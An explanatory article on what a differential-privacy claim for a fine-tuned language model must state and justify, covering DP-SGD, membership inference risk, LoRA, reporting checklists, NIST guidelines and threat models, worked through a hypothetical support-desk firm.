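# What a differential-privacy claim for a fine-tuned language model must state and justify

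## How DP-SGD limits what a fine-tuned model reveals

A randomised procedure that releases something computed from a dataset, such as an average or a trained model, is differentially private (DP) if changing one person's data, or one document, barely changes the probability of each possible output. Language model developers use DP when fine-tuning, which means taking a model already trained on a large body of public text and training it further on a smaller collection for a particular job. That collection is often private, such as emails or patient notes. The standard method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), limits each record's influence on the model and adds random noise to mask what remains. Developers usually report the result in a short phrase such as "differentially private with ε = 8". To judge this claim, a reader has to know what ε bounds and which training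 steps produce the bound.

### Why fine-tuning leaks

Language models memorise some of what they train on. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2021 that OpenAI's GPT-2 could reproduce passages of its training data word for word. Membership inference is a less ambitious attack, in which the attacker already has a text and tries to determine whether it was in the training set. This can still cause harm. If a hospital fine-tunes a model on the notes of patients with one disease, an attacker who learns that a patient's note was in the training set also learns that patient's diagnosis.

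Membership inference often fails against large pre-trained models because the training set is enormous and each text passes through training only a few times. Fine-tuning datasets are small, and the model commonly goes over them several times. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) measures how much this matters, using an attack that needs only the public model from which fine-tuning started and the probabilities that the fine-tuned model assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word). The attack looks at the positions in a candidate text where the fine-tuned model's top guess is wrong, and compares the increases in the correct token's probability after fine-tuning with the decreases. For texts in the training set, the increases outweigh the decreases, because training corrects the model most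 strongly where it was wrong.

The attack's threshold was set so that it wrongly flagged 1% of texts the model had never trained on. With Llama-2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Meta, fine-tuned on news articles, the attack caught 99.0% of the texts the model had trained on. With GPT-2-XL, a smaller model, it caught 54.1% after only one pass over the data.

Those models had no privacy protection. An ad hoc defence that stops this attack might still fail against a better one. A DP guarantee limits how well any attack that works from the output can do, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

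### The guarantee as a limit on an attacker

Let M be the mechanism, meaning the randomised procedure together with everything it outputs, and let D and D′ be neighbouring datasets, which differ in the data of one unit. The mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Here M is the fine-tuning run, and its output is the trained weights. The datasets are fixed, and the probabilities come from randomness in the run, mainly the noise it adds. S might be the set of all models that give a particular phone number a high probability after a particular name. The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped, so no outcome can be much more likely under one dataset than under the other.

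The factor e^ε is the main limit. At ε = 0 and δ = 0, the two output distributions are identical and the output carries no information about the data. The factor is about 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 2,981 at ε = 8. The second number, δ, is an additive allowance for rare outputs that break the e^ε limit. The definition alone would permit a mechanism that publishes somebody's record with probability δ, which is one reason developers choose a tiny δ. In their practitioner guide *How to DP-fy ML*, Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023) point out that the common mechanisms based on Gaussian noise do not fail this way, because when they exceed ε, a somewhat larger ε still holds.

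The same ε means different things depending on what counts as one unit and, separately, on whether neighbouring datasets differ by adding, replacing or blanking out that unit.

The inequality has a direct reading as a limit on a statistical test, and Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, build their whole treatment on it. Suppose an attacker knows both D, which contains a certain record, and D′, which does not. The attacker sees the mechanism's output and must decide which dataset produced it. Let S be the set of outputs on which the attacker declares "the record was there". Then Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] is the attacker's false positive rate, α, and Pr[M(D) ∈ S] is the detection rate. So the definition becomes

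detection rate ≤ e^ε · α + δ.

With ε = 1, an attacker who accepts 1% false positives detects at most about 2.7% of true cases, hardly better than random guessing. With ε = 8, the bound exceeds 100% at that false positive rate, and it restricts the attacker only at rates below about one false positive in 3,000. This attacker also knows far more than the one in the Llama-2 experiment, who does not know the rest of the training set.

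### Adding Gaussian noise

The basic way to obtain such a guarantee is to compute the quantity of interest and add noise from a normal (Gaussian) distribution. The amount of noise has to match the sensitivity, which is the greatest distance by which the true answer can move between two neighbouring datasets. For an answer that is a list of numbers, such as a gradient, distance means ordinary Euclidean length. Dong and colleagues describe the privacy of this Gaussian mechanism with a single number:

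μ = sensitivity / standard deviation of the noise.

The attacker's problem is then at least as hard as seeing one number and deciding whether it came from a bell curve centred at 0 or one centred at μ, both with a standard deviation of 1. If μ is small, the curves overlap almost entirely. Dong and colleagues regard μ = 0.5 as reasonably private, μ = 1 as borderline and μ = 3 as basically not private, since at μ = 3 an attacker can keep both the false positive and false negative rates at 7%.

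Every value of μ corresponds to a whole curve of (ε, δ) pairs:

δ(ε) = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The formula is exact, and Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, shows where it comes from. For any output, take the logarithm of how much more probable it is under D than under D′. This is the privacy loss, a measure of the evidence which that output gives the attacker. With Gaussian noise and the worst-case pair of datasets, the privacy loss is itself normal: its mean is μ²/2 if D is the true dataset and −μ²/2 if D′ is, and its standard deviation is μ in both cases. The set S that strains the definition most consists of the outputs whose privacy loss exceeds ε. That set has probability Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) under D and Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2) under D′. Subtracting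 e^ε times the second from the first leaves the smallest δ that makes the inequality true.

For μ = 1, the formula gives the following pairs. The last column shows the limit on the detection rate for an attacker who accepts 1% false positives.

| ε | δ(ε) | Limit on detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.127 | 15.4% |
| 2 | 0.021 | 9.5% |
| 3 | 0.0015 | 20.2% |
| 4 | 0.000047 | 54.6% |
| 5 | 0.00000058 | none |

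All five rows describe the same mechanism with the same noise. A developer could correctly report it as ε = 2 or as ε = 5, so an ε without its δ cannot be checked. The limits in the last column are all true, but most are loose, and at ε = 5 the limit is 148%, which rules nothing out. The test between the two bell curves gives the exact figure, 9.2%. For a given detection rate, *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2026) gives the minimum false positive rate for a mechanism with parameter μ as Φ(Φ⁻¹(detection rate) − μ). At μ = 1, an attacker who wants to catch half of the true cases must accept a false positive rate of at least 16%.

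### Composition and post-processing

Training takes hundreds or thousands of steps, and every step uses the private data again. Composition is the rule for adding up what the steps reveal together. Steinke gives the example of an employer who sees only a count of employees receiving cancer treatment. If the count goes up on the day a new person joins, two totals that are harmless separately together reveal a diagnosis. The simplest rule is to add up the εs and the δs of the releases. For Gaussian noise, a much better rule is to add up the squares of the μ values. A hundred releases with μ = 0.1 each are together as revealing as one release with μ = 1, which means ε ≈ 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Simple addition would give about ε = 45 for the same δ. The Gaussian rule also holds when each release depends on the results of earlier ones, as it does in training, where each gradient depends on the weights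 that the previous steps produced. Using a random part of the data at each step further reduces what DP-SGD reveals, and an accountant, usually a piece of software, works out the total.

The second property, post-processing, is that anything computed from a mechanism's output without going back to the private data carries the same guarantee. This holds because any test an attacker runs on the processed result is also a test on the original output, and the inequality already covers all such tests. An attacker can therefore query a DP-trained model or study its weights as much as they like, and the developer can compress the model or build it into a product, without weakening the guarantee. But going back to the private records to choose between two versions of the model is a new use of the data, and its privacy loss adds to the total.

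### One step of DP-SGD

Ordinary training repeatedly takes a batch of records, computes the gradient (the direction in which to change the weights so that the model's error on those records falls) and moves the weights a little in that direction. Song and colleagues proposed a private version, which adds noise, for linear classifiers in 2013, and Bassily and colleagues sharpened its analysis in 2014. The algorithm that developers now apply to language models comes from *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi and colleagues, 2016), which adapted the private version to deep neural networks and introduced a tighter way of adding up the privacy loss. One step, as Ponomareva and colleagues describe it, works as follows.

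1. Draw a batch at random, including each of the N training records with probability q = B/N, where B is the intended batch size.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each record in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient: if its length exceeds a chosen limit C, shrink it to length C and keep its direction.
4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
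6. Divide by B.
7. Move the weights against the result, by an amount that the learning rate sets.

Only steps 3 to 5 make the output private. Clipping is needed because a neural network's gradients have no built-in size limit. It sets the sensitivity by ensuring that adding or removing one record changes the sum by at most C. The noise has standard deviation σC, so a step that is certain to include the record has μ = C/(σC) = 1/σ. Because C cancels, ε depends on σ but not on C. Steps 6 and 7 are post-processing, so the same method also works with other optimisers, such as Adam.

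Suppose a model has two weights and a batch holds two records. Record A has the gradient (3, 4), of length 5, and record B has (0.3, −0.4), of length 0.5. With C = 1, clipping turns A's gradient into (0.6, 0.8) and leaves B's unchanged. The sum is (0.9, 0.4). With σ = 1, the noise has standard deviation 1 in each coordinate. If the draw is (−0.7, 1.1), the noisy sum is (0.2, 1.5). Dividing by the batch size, 2, gives (0.1, 0.75), and a learning rate of 0.1 changes the weights by (−0.01, −0.075).

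Without record A, the sum before noise is (0.3, −0.4), exactly 1 away from the earlier sum, which is the most that clipping allows. An attacker who saw the noisy sum (0.2, 1.5) and knew everything except whether A took part could calculate that this output is about 2.6 times as probable with A as without. That is some evidence that A took part, but far from proof. If the noise had been (−0.9, −0.5), the same calculation would have mildly favored the wrong conclusion, that A was absent. Without clipping, A would have moved the sum by 5 instead of 1. The same noise level would then give μ = 5, and the attacker would nearly always be right.

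Ordinary deep learning also clips gradients, for stability, and clipping the batch's average gradient is usually enough. DP-SGD has to clip each record's gradient before averaging. If it clipped only the average, a single record with a huge gradient could still change the average's direction, so the noise would have to be large enough to hide the entire batch's contribution.

Some papers use σ for the standard deviation of the noise, and others use it for the noise multiplier, which is the standard deviation divided by the clipping norm C. Ponomareva and colleagues warn that the privacy calculation needs the multiplier, so using the standard deviation instead gives the wrong ε unless C is 1.

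DP-SGD makes the model less accurate because clipping distorts large gradients and the noise makes the sum of the gradients less precise. Larger batches help, because the useful part of the sum grows with the number of records whose gradients point in a similar direction, while the noise stays the same size. Training more weights increases the effect of the noise, because each weight receives its own noise and the total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of weights.

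### Training only LoRA matrices

The number of weights in large language models looked like a serious obstacle to DP-SGD. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) largely avoids it by keeping the pre-trained weights fixed and training small additions to them. For a weight matrix W with a rows and b columns, the fine-tuned model uses W + LR, where L has a rows and r columns, R has r rows and b columns, and r is a small number such as 16. For a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix with r = 16, LoRA trains 32,768 numbers instead of just over a million.

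DP-SGD then runs as before, but only on the entries of L and R. At the same σ, sampling rate and number of steps, ε stays the same, because its calculation doesn't involve the number of weights. Accuracy, memory use and training time do change. In *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Yu, Naik and colleagues (2022) trained 0.94% of the parameters of RoBERTa-Large, a text-classification model, which by the square-root rule cuts the total length of the noise to about a tenth. They also offer the intuition that noise in every weight can wipe out what the model learned in pre-training, whereas noise in L and R disturbs it in only a few directions. Computing a separate gradient for each record also takes less memory and time. In the journal version, Yu, Naik and colleagues (2024) report 6.1 GB of memory and 271 seconds per pass over one dataset, against 27.9 GB and 715 seconds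 when DP-SGD trains all the weights.

LoRA without the clipping and noise reduces memorisation but offers no privacy guarantee. In experiments by Ilić and colleagues, switching Llama-2-7B from full fine-tuning to LoRA cut the attack's detection rate on the news articles from 99.0% to 17.6%. On a different news dataset, the same attack detected 46.7% of the training texts of a LoRA-tuned Llama-2. LoRA's protection therefore appears to depend on the data, and no theorem limits what a stronger attack would find.

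Private fine-tuning of language models became practical in 2021, when Yu and colleagues first circulated their work. Earlier that year, reparametrized gradient perturbation, a related method that also clips and noises low-rank gradients, had reached an average accuracy of 83.9% on four standard language tasks at ε = 8. Yu and colleagues reached 90.3% at ε = 6.7, against 93.4% for ordinary fine-tuning without privacy. They attribute part of the improvement over the earlier method to larger models and better privacy accounting. They were also surprised to find that private training reduced performance less in larger models. On a text-generation task, GPT-2-Medium dropped 5.1 points and the larger GPT-2-XL dropped 4.3 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference texts.

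Even this result needs a qualification. In a footnote to the journal version, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their code shuffled the data into batches, but they calculated ε as if each batch were an independent random draw.

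## The parts of a complete claim, and which of them need justifying

A bare "ε = 6.7" would have omitted the fact that Yu and colleagues' code shuffled its batches, along with several other facts that the number's meaning depends on. Suppose a firm fine-tunes a language model on 100,000 messages that 5,000 customers sent to its support desk, with at most 50 messages from any one customer. The firm uses LoRA with 10 million trained parameters and runs DP-SGD for 1,000 steps, with an expected batch of 1,000 messages and a noise multiplier σ of about 1. The only line about privacy in its documentation is "ε = 2, δ = 10⁻⁶".

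The firm's ε of 2 is plausible. Each message enters a given batch with probability q = 0.01, and training goes over the data about ten times, so a privacy accountant will return an ε of about 2 for a single message if the batches are independent random draws. But differential privacy is a relation between a mechanism, a rule for which datasets count as neighbours, ε and δ. The firm has given only ε and δ, so "trained with ε = 2" is neither true nor false until the mechanism and the neighbour rule are specified. The claim may well be true if the mechanism is one training run and neighbouring datasets differ in one message. If they differ in everything that one customer wrote, the same run with the same noise satisfies the definition only with a much larger ε.

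Stating every part of a claim does not make it useful. Suppose the firm published all 100,000 messages word for word. This would satisfy differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = 0 if neighbours were defined as datasets that differ only in one customer's billing code, which the publishing script never reads. The claim would be true, but it would not protect the contents of the messages.

### Stating, proving and justifying

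A DP claim therefore involves three separate jobs. One is stating the claim, which means describing the mechanism, the neighbouring relation and its other parts. This takes little time if the team kept records.

Proving a differential-privacy claim means showing that the privacy inequality holds for the procedure that actually ran. Developers seldom write a new proof. They rely on the published analysis of DP-SGD and on an accountant that evaluates it, but they still have to check that their code meets the conditions of the analysis. The code must clip each record's gradient separately, scale the noise to the clipping norm, and draw batches the way the accountant assumes.

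Justifying a differential-privacy claim means arguing that the choices behind it suit the people whose text is in the data. This can't be proved mathematically, because it depends on facts such as how many messages a customer sends, how much a leaked message would harm that customer, and who can query the model.

Justifying one part of a claim does not make up for failing to justify another. The proof of the ε that Yu and colleagues report has a gap, which would remain even if everyone agreed that 6.7 was a sensible target. The firm that publishes its messages has a valid proof, but of a guarantee that no customer cares about.

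### The reporting list

Ponomareva and colleagues observe that papers often report only ε and perhaps δ. They ask developers to report all of the following.

1. The setting. In central DP, the people in the data trust whoever trains the model to run the mechanism correctly. In local DP, noise protects the data before it leaves a person's device.
2. The data accesses that the guarantee covers. Developers use private data for more than the final training run: they compute statistics, compare model designs and try out learning rates. A reader needs to know which of these uses ε includes.
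3. The mechanism's output. The standard analysis of DP-SGD treats the noisy gradients from every step as published. The guarantee therefore extends to every intermediate version of the model, even if the developer releases only the last.
4. The unit of privacy, including whether the guarantee protects the whole record or only part of it, such as its label.
5. The neighbouring relation: add or remove one unit, replace one, or zero one out.
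6. The type of accounting. Two common types are Rényi DP (RDP) and privacy loss distributions (PLD), which are different ways of tracking the privacy loss over many steps.
7. The assumptions behind the accounting, and whether training met them. If a team shuffled its data but used an accountant for Poisson sampling, Ponomareva and colleagues recommend also reporting an ε that takes no credit for random sampling.
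8. The formal result, for the final model and for the tuning that preceded it.
9. The code, open where possible and built on standard libraries.

A developer can complete this list truthfully and still have made poor choices. Ponomareva and colleagues give advice on those choices elsewhere in their guide, but the advice depends on the entries in this list. For example, their recommended ranges for ε assume that the unit is a person, or that each person contributes at most one example. If the firm's unit is a message and some customers sent 50, it cannot cite those ranges to support its ε of 2.

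Even a few entries make a claim easier to check. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) describes experiments much like the firm's, with DP-SGD applied to LoRA matrices. The paper names the implementation (Opacus, an open-source library) and the accountant (PLD, with credit for random sampling). Anyone checking the resulting ε therefore knows to look first at the code that forms the batches.

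### Two completed statements

*Granularity is crucial when applying differential privacy to text* (Vu, Igamberdiev and Habernal, 2024) reports the items on the list for machine translation models trained with DP-SGD. The privacy unit was a sentence in some runs and a whole document in others. One of the datasets consists of real customer support conversations, so the situation resembles the firm's.

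*A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (McMahan, Xu and Zhang, 2024) did the same for word-prediction models that Google has put into Gboard, its phone keyboard. These models are small, with about 6.4 million parameters, and are trained by federated learning, in which each phone computes an update from its own text and a server adds up the updates from thousands of phones and adds noise. The training method is DP-FTRL, a relative of DP-SGD. Because it correlates the noise across steps, it does not need random sampling, which is hard to arrange when phones take part only while idle and charging.

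| Item | Vu and colleagues | McMahan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Central DP, with trust in the service provider | The same |
| Data accesses covered | One training run, without tuning | One training run, without tuning or the choice of the final version |
| Output | All noisy gradients, so every version of the model | The same, including the versions sent to phones |
| Unit | A sentence of at most 64 to 128 tokens, or a whole document of up to 1,700 | All the data on one device |
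| Neighbouring relation | Add or remove one unit | Zero out one device |
| Accounting | RDP | Zero-concentrated DP and PLD |
| Assumptions | Poisson sampling, which the code carries out | A minimum gap between two uses of the same device, which a timer on the phone enforces |
| Result | ε of 1, 10, 40, 99, 400 and 990 at δ = 10⁻⁸ | ε from 1.234 (Portuguese in Brazil) to 11.58 (Spanish in Mexico) at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ |
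| Code | Based on an open-source framework | Core algorithm and key parts of the system are open source |

Both statements are far more informative than the firm's line, but neither is complete. Vu and colleagues omit the ε values of 313 and 3,130 that they used on a dataset of European Parliament speeches. They also write that group privacy can extend the sentence-level guarantee to documents, although the body of their paper explains why this does not work. For a group of k units, the conversion multiplies δ by k·e^((k−1)ε). With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁸, the new δ passes 1 once a document has 17 sentences, and a δ above 1 guarantees nothing. The longest support conversation in their data has 99 utterances. A reader who trusted the remark would wrongly believe that the sentence-level models protect whole conversations.

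The Gboard statement is strongest in its explanation of the privacy unit. McMahan and colleagues explain that a device-level guarantee is equivalent to a person-level one for somebody with one phone, stronger when several people share a phone, and weaker for somebody who uses two. This tells readers which users get less protection than they might expect.

The accounting entry also lets readers compare models reported at different values of δ. Zero-concentrated DP is a variant of the definition with a single parameter, ρ, and for Gaussian noise ρ = μ²/2, where μ is the ratio of sensitivity to noise. Google's researchers report ρ next to ε. An earlier paper on the same keyboard, *Prompt Public Large Language Models to Synthesize Data for Private On-device Applications* (2024), gives ρ = 0.42 for the model for English in India, which the PLD accountant converts to ε = 5.95 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Anyone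 can use ρ to redo the conversion at another developer's δ. At δ = 10⁻⁵, the same training run has an ε of about 4.0.

McMahan and colleagues took most of their wording from that paper and from *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023), changing little except the numbers, which makes the numbers comparable. They report that the model for Spanish in Spain went from ε = 9.01 to ε = 4. The unit, the neighbouring relation and δ are the same for both figures, so the drop is a real gain in privacy.

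Neither statement covers tuning. Both disclose this, as the list requires, but the ε for everything the developers did with the private data is higher than the reported ε by an amount nobody has calculated.

### What NIST's guidelines add

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) in March 2025. NIST's example of a claim that needs evaluating is a software vendor's promise that nobody will be able to re-identify a person in a database. The guidelines revise a draft by Near and Darais (2023), mainly to make its language more precise. They keep the draft's two organising ideas, a "pyramid" of the components on which a guarantee depends and a set of "privacy hazards", or common mistakes. The details that follow come from the draft.

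ε is at the top of the pyramid and the unit of privacy is directly beneath it. Further down come the algorithms and their correct implementation, the threat model, security, access control and the way the organisation collects its data. Each component can protect people only as well as the ones below it allow. This is the main addition to the list of Ponomareva and colleagues, which deals with the training procedure and its analysis. If somebody steals the firm's archive of raw messages, the ε of its model no longer matters to the customers. The same applies to other releases. An exact statistic or a sample conversation that the firm publishes from the same messages gains nothing from the noise in the model's training.

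Near and Darais also offer a test for the unit of privacy. The analyst describes a harm as two situations that an attacker would like to tell apart, writes down the dataset for each, and checks whether the two datasets are neighbours. In their example, a coffee stand sells 632 pumpkin spice lattes in a month, 610 of them to one customer. The attacker knows everybody else's purchases and wants to know whether this customer bought fewer than 30 or more than 200. If the unit is one purchase, these datasets are not neighbours, so differential privacy does not guarantee that the attacker can't find out.

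The firm can apply the test to two situations, for example one in which a certain customer wrote 20 messages about an unpaid debt and one in which the customer wrote none. The datasets differ in 20 messages, so the ε of 2 for one message is not the limit on how well an attacker can tell these situations apart. Near and Darais consider the unit in many ways more important to real-world privacy than ε, and they recommend protecting all of one person's data by default. They are less confident about text, because an email from one person may reveal something about another, and they accept that a meaningful unit can be difficult or even impossible to define.

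Their remaining, more routine advice is to use well-tested libraries instead of custom noise-adding code, to compare two values of ε only if the δs are equal, and to publish the original parameters, such as ρ, so that others can convert them. They do not set a value of ε that a claim must meet, because they regard the choice as an open research question. They present the guidelines as a first step towards standards and certification, so following them does not earn a developer a certificate.

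### Whether a correct theorem needs defending

Differential privacy appeals partly because it seems to make this kind of argument unnecessary. Older methods removed names and addresses from data and relied on guesses about what an attacker could know. Near and Darais recall how such a guess failed in 1997, when Latanya Sweeney combined gender, zip code and birth date from public voter rolls to find the Massachusetts governor's record in "de-identified" medical data. Differential privacy needs no such guess. In *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy*, Amin, Kulesza and Vassilvitskii (2024) attribute its robustness to its worst-case assumptions about what attackers can do and know. The privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines recalls on the blog *Ted is writing things* that computer scientists converged on it because it limits leakage "regardless of the attack", and that many seemed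 to regard it as the right notion politically and even morally.

This leads to the strict position that a developer with a correct theorem need not justify the claim further. The inequality already covers an attacker with unlimited computing power who knows every other record, so on this view, asking the developer to discuss realistic attackers and plausible harms brings back the guesswork that the definition was meant to remove.

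The differential-privacy inequality limits how well any attacker can tell neighbouring datasets apart, whatever the attacker knows or can do. It may not cover what the attacker wants to find out, because the developer chooses which datasets are neighbours. Vu and colleagues give a customer-support example in which a customer's name appears in the customer's own line and again in the agent's reply. They describe this as breaking the sentence-level guarantee. The inequality for a single sentence still holds, but it does not follow that the customer has little influence on the model, and no privacy accountant checks that inference.

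*Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) raises a similar objection about another kind of training, which adjusts a model using people's choices between pairs of its answers. It concludes that the privacy model of DP-SGD fits this method poorly. Ponomareva and colleagues, who favour differential privacy, cite a 2022 finding by Brown and colleagues that neither DP nor removing sensitive details fully meets the privacy expectations of the people who wrote the training text. One reason is that the harm in revealing a piece of text depends on the context.

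In *Thinking Outside of the Differential Privacy Box*, Meisenbacher and Matthes (2024) question whether the benefits of DP in language processing justify its restrictions. They studied DP-Prompt, in which a language model paraphrases a private text and randomises its choice of words. After comparing rewriting with and without the DP guarantee, they concluded that researchers need to discuss more carefully what DP adds. Their experiments are weak evidence about DP-SGD, because rewriting has to hide the content of each text separately, while training only has to hide one record's share in a sum over many. Their question still applies to the firm, which should be able to tell its customers how an ε of 2 benefits them.

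A correct theorem establishes the differential-privacy inequality, so the developer does not have to show that the model resists any particular attack. The developer still has to justify the choice of privacy unit, the decision about whom to trust, and the size of ε and δ, because the theorem would be just as correct if these were chosen badly.

### What the firm has left out

The reporting list has nine entries, and the firm has supplied part of one, the formal result. The table shows what the firm still has to write and what would support each entry.

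| Missing part | What the firm must say | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Whether the firm or a contractor trains on the raw messages | Reasons for customers to trust that party |
| Data accesses | Whether it also used the messages to choose settings or compare versions | Logs of every run, and an ε that includes them |
| Output | Whether the guarantee covers only the final LoRA matrices or every saved version | The standard analysis, if nothing except noisy gradients carries information from the messages into training |
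| Unit | Whether it protects a message or a customer, and whether a long message counts as one record or several | An argument that the unit suits customers who sent up to 50 messages |
| Neighbouring relation | Whether datasets differ by adding, replacing or zeroing out a unit | A match with the relation that the accountant assumes |
| Accounting | Which accountant it used, and the exact σ | A calculation that others can repeat |
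| Sampling | Whether batches were independent draws or slices of a shuffled list | The code that loads the data |
| Size of ε and δ | Why 2 and 10⁻⁶ are small enough | An argument about what customers stand to lose |
| Code | Where others can inspect it | Use of a standard library |

The firm already has most of this information, including the exact noise multiplier. It should report the exact value because "about 1" is too vague for repeating the calculation.

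If the answers are the usual ones, a fuller claim might read: "We trained this model ourselves on unprotected messages, and customers have to trust that we did so correctly. The LoRA matrices from the final training run satisfy differential privacy with ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁶ for adding or removing one support message. These figures do not account for the trial runs we used to choose our settings. Protection is weaker for customers who sent many messages." The numbers are the same as in the original line, but a customer who wrote to the support desk 30 times can now see that they apply to each message, not to everything the customer wrote.

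## Stating the threat model

The firm's customers can judge its ε of 2 only if they know which attackers the guarantee covers. That depends on who handles the messages before any noise protects them, what leaves the firm afterwards, and how the guarantee accounts for what an attacker already knows.

### Who sees the raw text

If the firm trains under central DP, its engineers can read all 100,000 messages. The ε of 2 does not limit what they learn, because it applies only to people who see nothing but the output of DP-SGD.

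Under local DP, each person's device adds the noise, so the definition compares single texts instead of datasets. For any two texts x and x′ that somebody might have written, and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[A(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(x′) ∈ S],

where A is the randomisation on the device. A message about an unpaid debt and a message about a broken kettle must therefore look almost alike by the time they reach the firm.

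Local DP greatly reduces accuracy. Suppose each customer's device computed the gradient of one message and added enough noise to hide it. In a batch of 1,000 messages, the combined noise would be at least √1,000, or about 32, times the noise that a trusted trainer adds once to the sum. Researchers who apply local DP to text have mostly weakened the definition, for instance by allowing dissimilar texts to be told apart more easily than similar ones.

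Ponomareva and colleagues describe a compromise called distributed DP. Each of n devices adds only about 1/√n of the noise that local DP would need, and a cryptographic protocol or sealed hardware reveals only the sum of the devices' contributions to the trainer. They prefer this to local DP where it is feasible, which is currently mostly in federated learning.

Central DP is a sensible choice for the firm because its support staff have to read the messages to answer them. The firm still has to name everyone else who receives the raw text. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Position: Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining*, warn that private fine-tuning works best with very large models, which people cannot run on their own devices, so their text goes to a company with more computing power. MobileBERT, a language model built for phones,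 has about 25 million parameters, a hundred to ten thousand times fewer than the models in the research on private fine-tuning. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini later added that interest in small models had grown a lot since they first wrote. If the firm fine-tunes on rented machines, its customers must also trust the company that owns them, and ε does not limit what that company can see.

### What the firm releases

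The same model can leave the firm in several forms. The following table, adapted from a list by Ponomareva and colleagues, shows what an attacker might access.

| What the attacker sees | Does ε limit what it reveals about a training message? |
|---|---|
| The raw messages or the prepared training set | No |
| The gradient of a single message | No |
| The noisy gradients, or any saved version of the model | Yes |
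| The final LoRA matrices | Yes |
| The model's answers through an API | Yes |

The noise enters between the second and third rows. Everything after that is post-processing, so the same guarantee covers the last three rows. For the first two rows, the firm has to rely on access control and on deleting what it no longer needs.

The guarantee also assumes that the random numbers used in training stay secret. Anyone who obtained the seed, the number from which the software generates all its randomness, could recreate the noise and subtract it. Even a leaked list of which messages entered which batch would weaken the guarantee, because much of the firm's protection comes from attackers not knowing this. A message that entered ten batches, the average in the firm's run, would then have an ε of about 19 at the same δ.

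A firm that offers only an API could train without noise and randomise the answers instead. Each answer uses up some of the privacy budget, so the firm has to cap the number of answers. Ponomareva and colleagues cite a study by van der Maaten and Hannun, who found that when the number of queries is large, DP training often gives better accuracy than randomising the answers at the same level of privacy. A support assistant that answers customers every day gets a large number of queries.

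### Claiming a smaller ε for the final model

If the firm publishes only its final LoRA matrices, attackers never see the 999 versions before them. The accountant still calculates ε as if the firm had published every version. Researchers call releasing only the final version the "hidden state" or "last iterate" setting, and they have tried since 2018 to prove a smaller ε for it.

Each later step adds fresh noise on top of whatever an early batch left in the weights, which may help hide that batch's influence. In 2022, Ye and Shokri and, separately, Altschuler and Talwar proved that for convex losses (bowl-shaped ones, like the error in linear regression) and under some further conditions, the ε of the final model stops growing after enough steps. The standard ε keeps growing for as long as training continues. These proofs don't cover language models, because their loss is not convex.

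*Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness* (Chien and Li, 2024) bounds privacy loss without assuming that the loss function is convex. For two training runs that differ in one record, let c be the most by which one update can multiply the distance between their weights. When each step trains on the full dataset, the bound divides the squared distance between the runs by the sum c⁻² + c⁻⁴ + c⁻⁶ + …, with one term for each later step. The larger this sum, the better the later noise hides the record. A convex loss with a small enough learning rate has c = 1, so 1,000 later steps make the sum 1,000. If c = 1.1, the sum never exceeds 4.8, however long training lasts, because the steps that add noise can also push the two runs apart.

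The bound still levels off, but only because Chien and Li confine the weights to a region of fixed size. They also require the gradient to change in a controlled way as the weights change (Hölder continuity), and they do not claim that neural networks in general meet this condition. The firm could meet the first condition by pulling its LoRA matrices back into a ball after every step, but it would struggle to prove the second for a language model. An earlier result, in Asoodeh and Diaz's *Privacy Loss of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent Might Converge* (2023), needs neither convexity nor smoothness, but it does need a confined region or a regulariser, a term that pulls the weights towards zero. Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024), in *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, consider such requirements unrealistic for large neural networks. A newer method adds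 noise to the training objective instead of to each step, but according to *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives* (2026), its analysis relies on generalised linear models, which do not include language models.

No theorem can prove a smaller ε for every loss when only the final model is released. Annamalai (2024), in *It's Our Loss*, constructed a loss for which the final model reveals exactly as much as all the versions together. Its gradient keeps a running total in the weights of the evidence about whether the record took part, and adds to it after each noisy update. An attacker who sees only the final model can read off this total. Annamalai confirmed the result by attacking the trained models, and the measured ε matched the standard one.

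Nobody would train a language model with such a loss, so the counterexample leaves open whether ordinary fine-tuning reveals less. Cebere and colleagues tested this by letting an attacker choose the gradients that the extra record contributes. Hiding the intermediate versions did not improve privacy when this record took part in every step. It also did not help when the record took part in only some steps, if the batches were large relative to the noise and the attacker also designed the loss. For records that took part in only some steps with small batches, they found strong evidence that hiding the intermediate versions improves privacy, though by less than for convex losses.

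Steinke, Nasr and colleagues (2024), in *The Last Iterate Advantage*, estimate ε rather than prove a bound on it. They treat the loss as linear, which means that a record's gradient never changes. The attacker then sees normal noise with variance σ²T, where T is the number of steps, plus the number of batches that the record entered if it was in the training data. In the firm's run, that number is about 10 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 32, which gives an ε of roughly 1.5. Even if this estimate were proven, the firm would gain little over its ε of 2.

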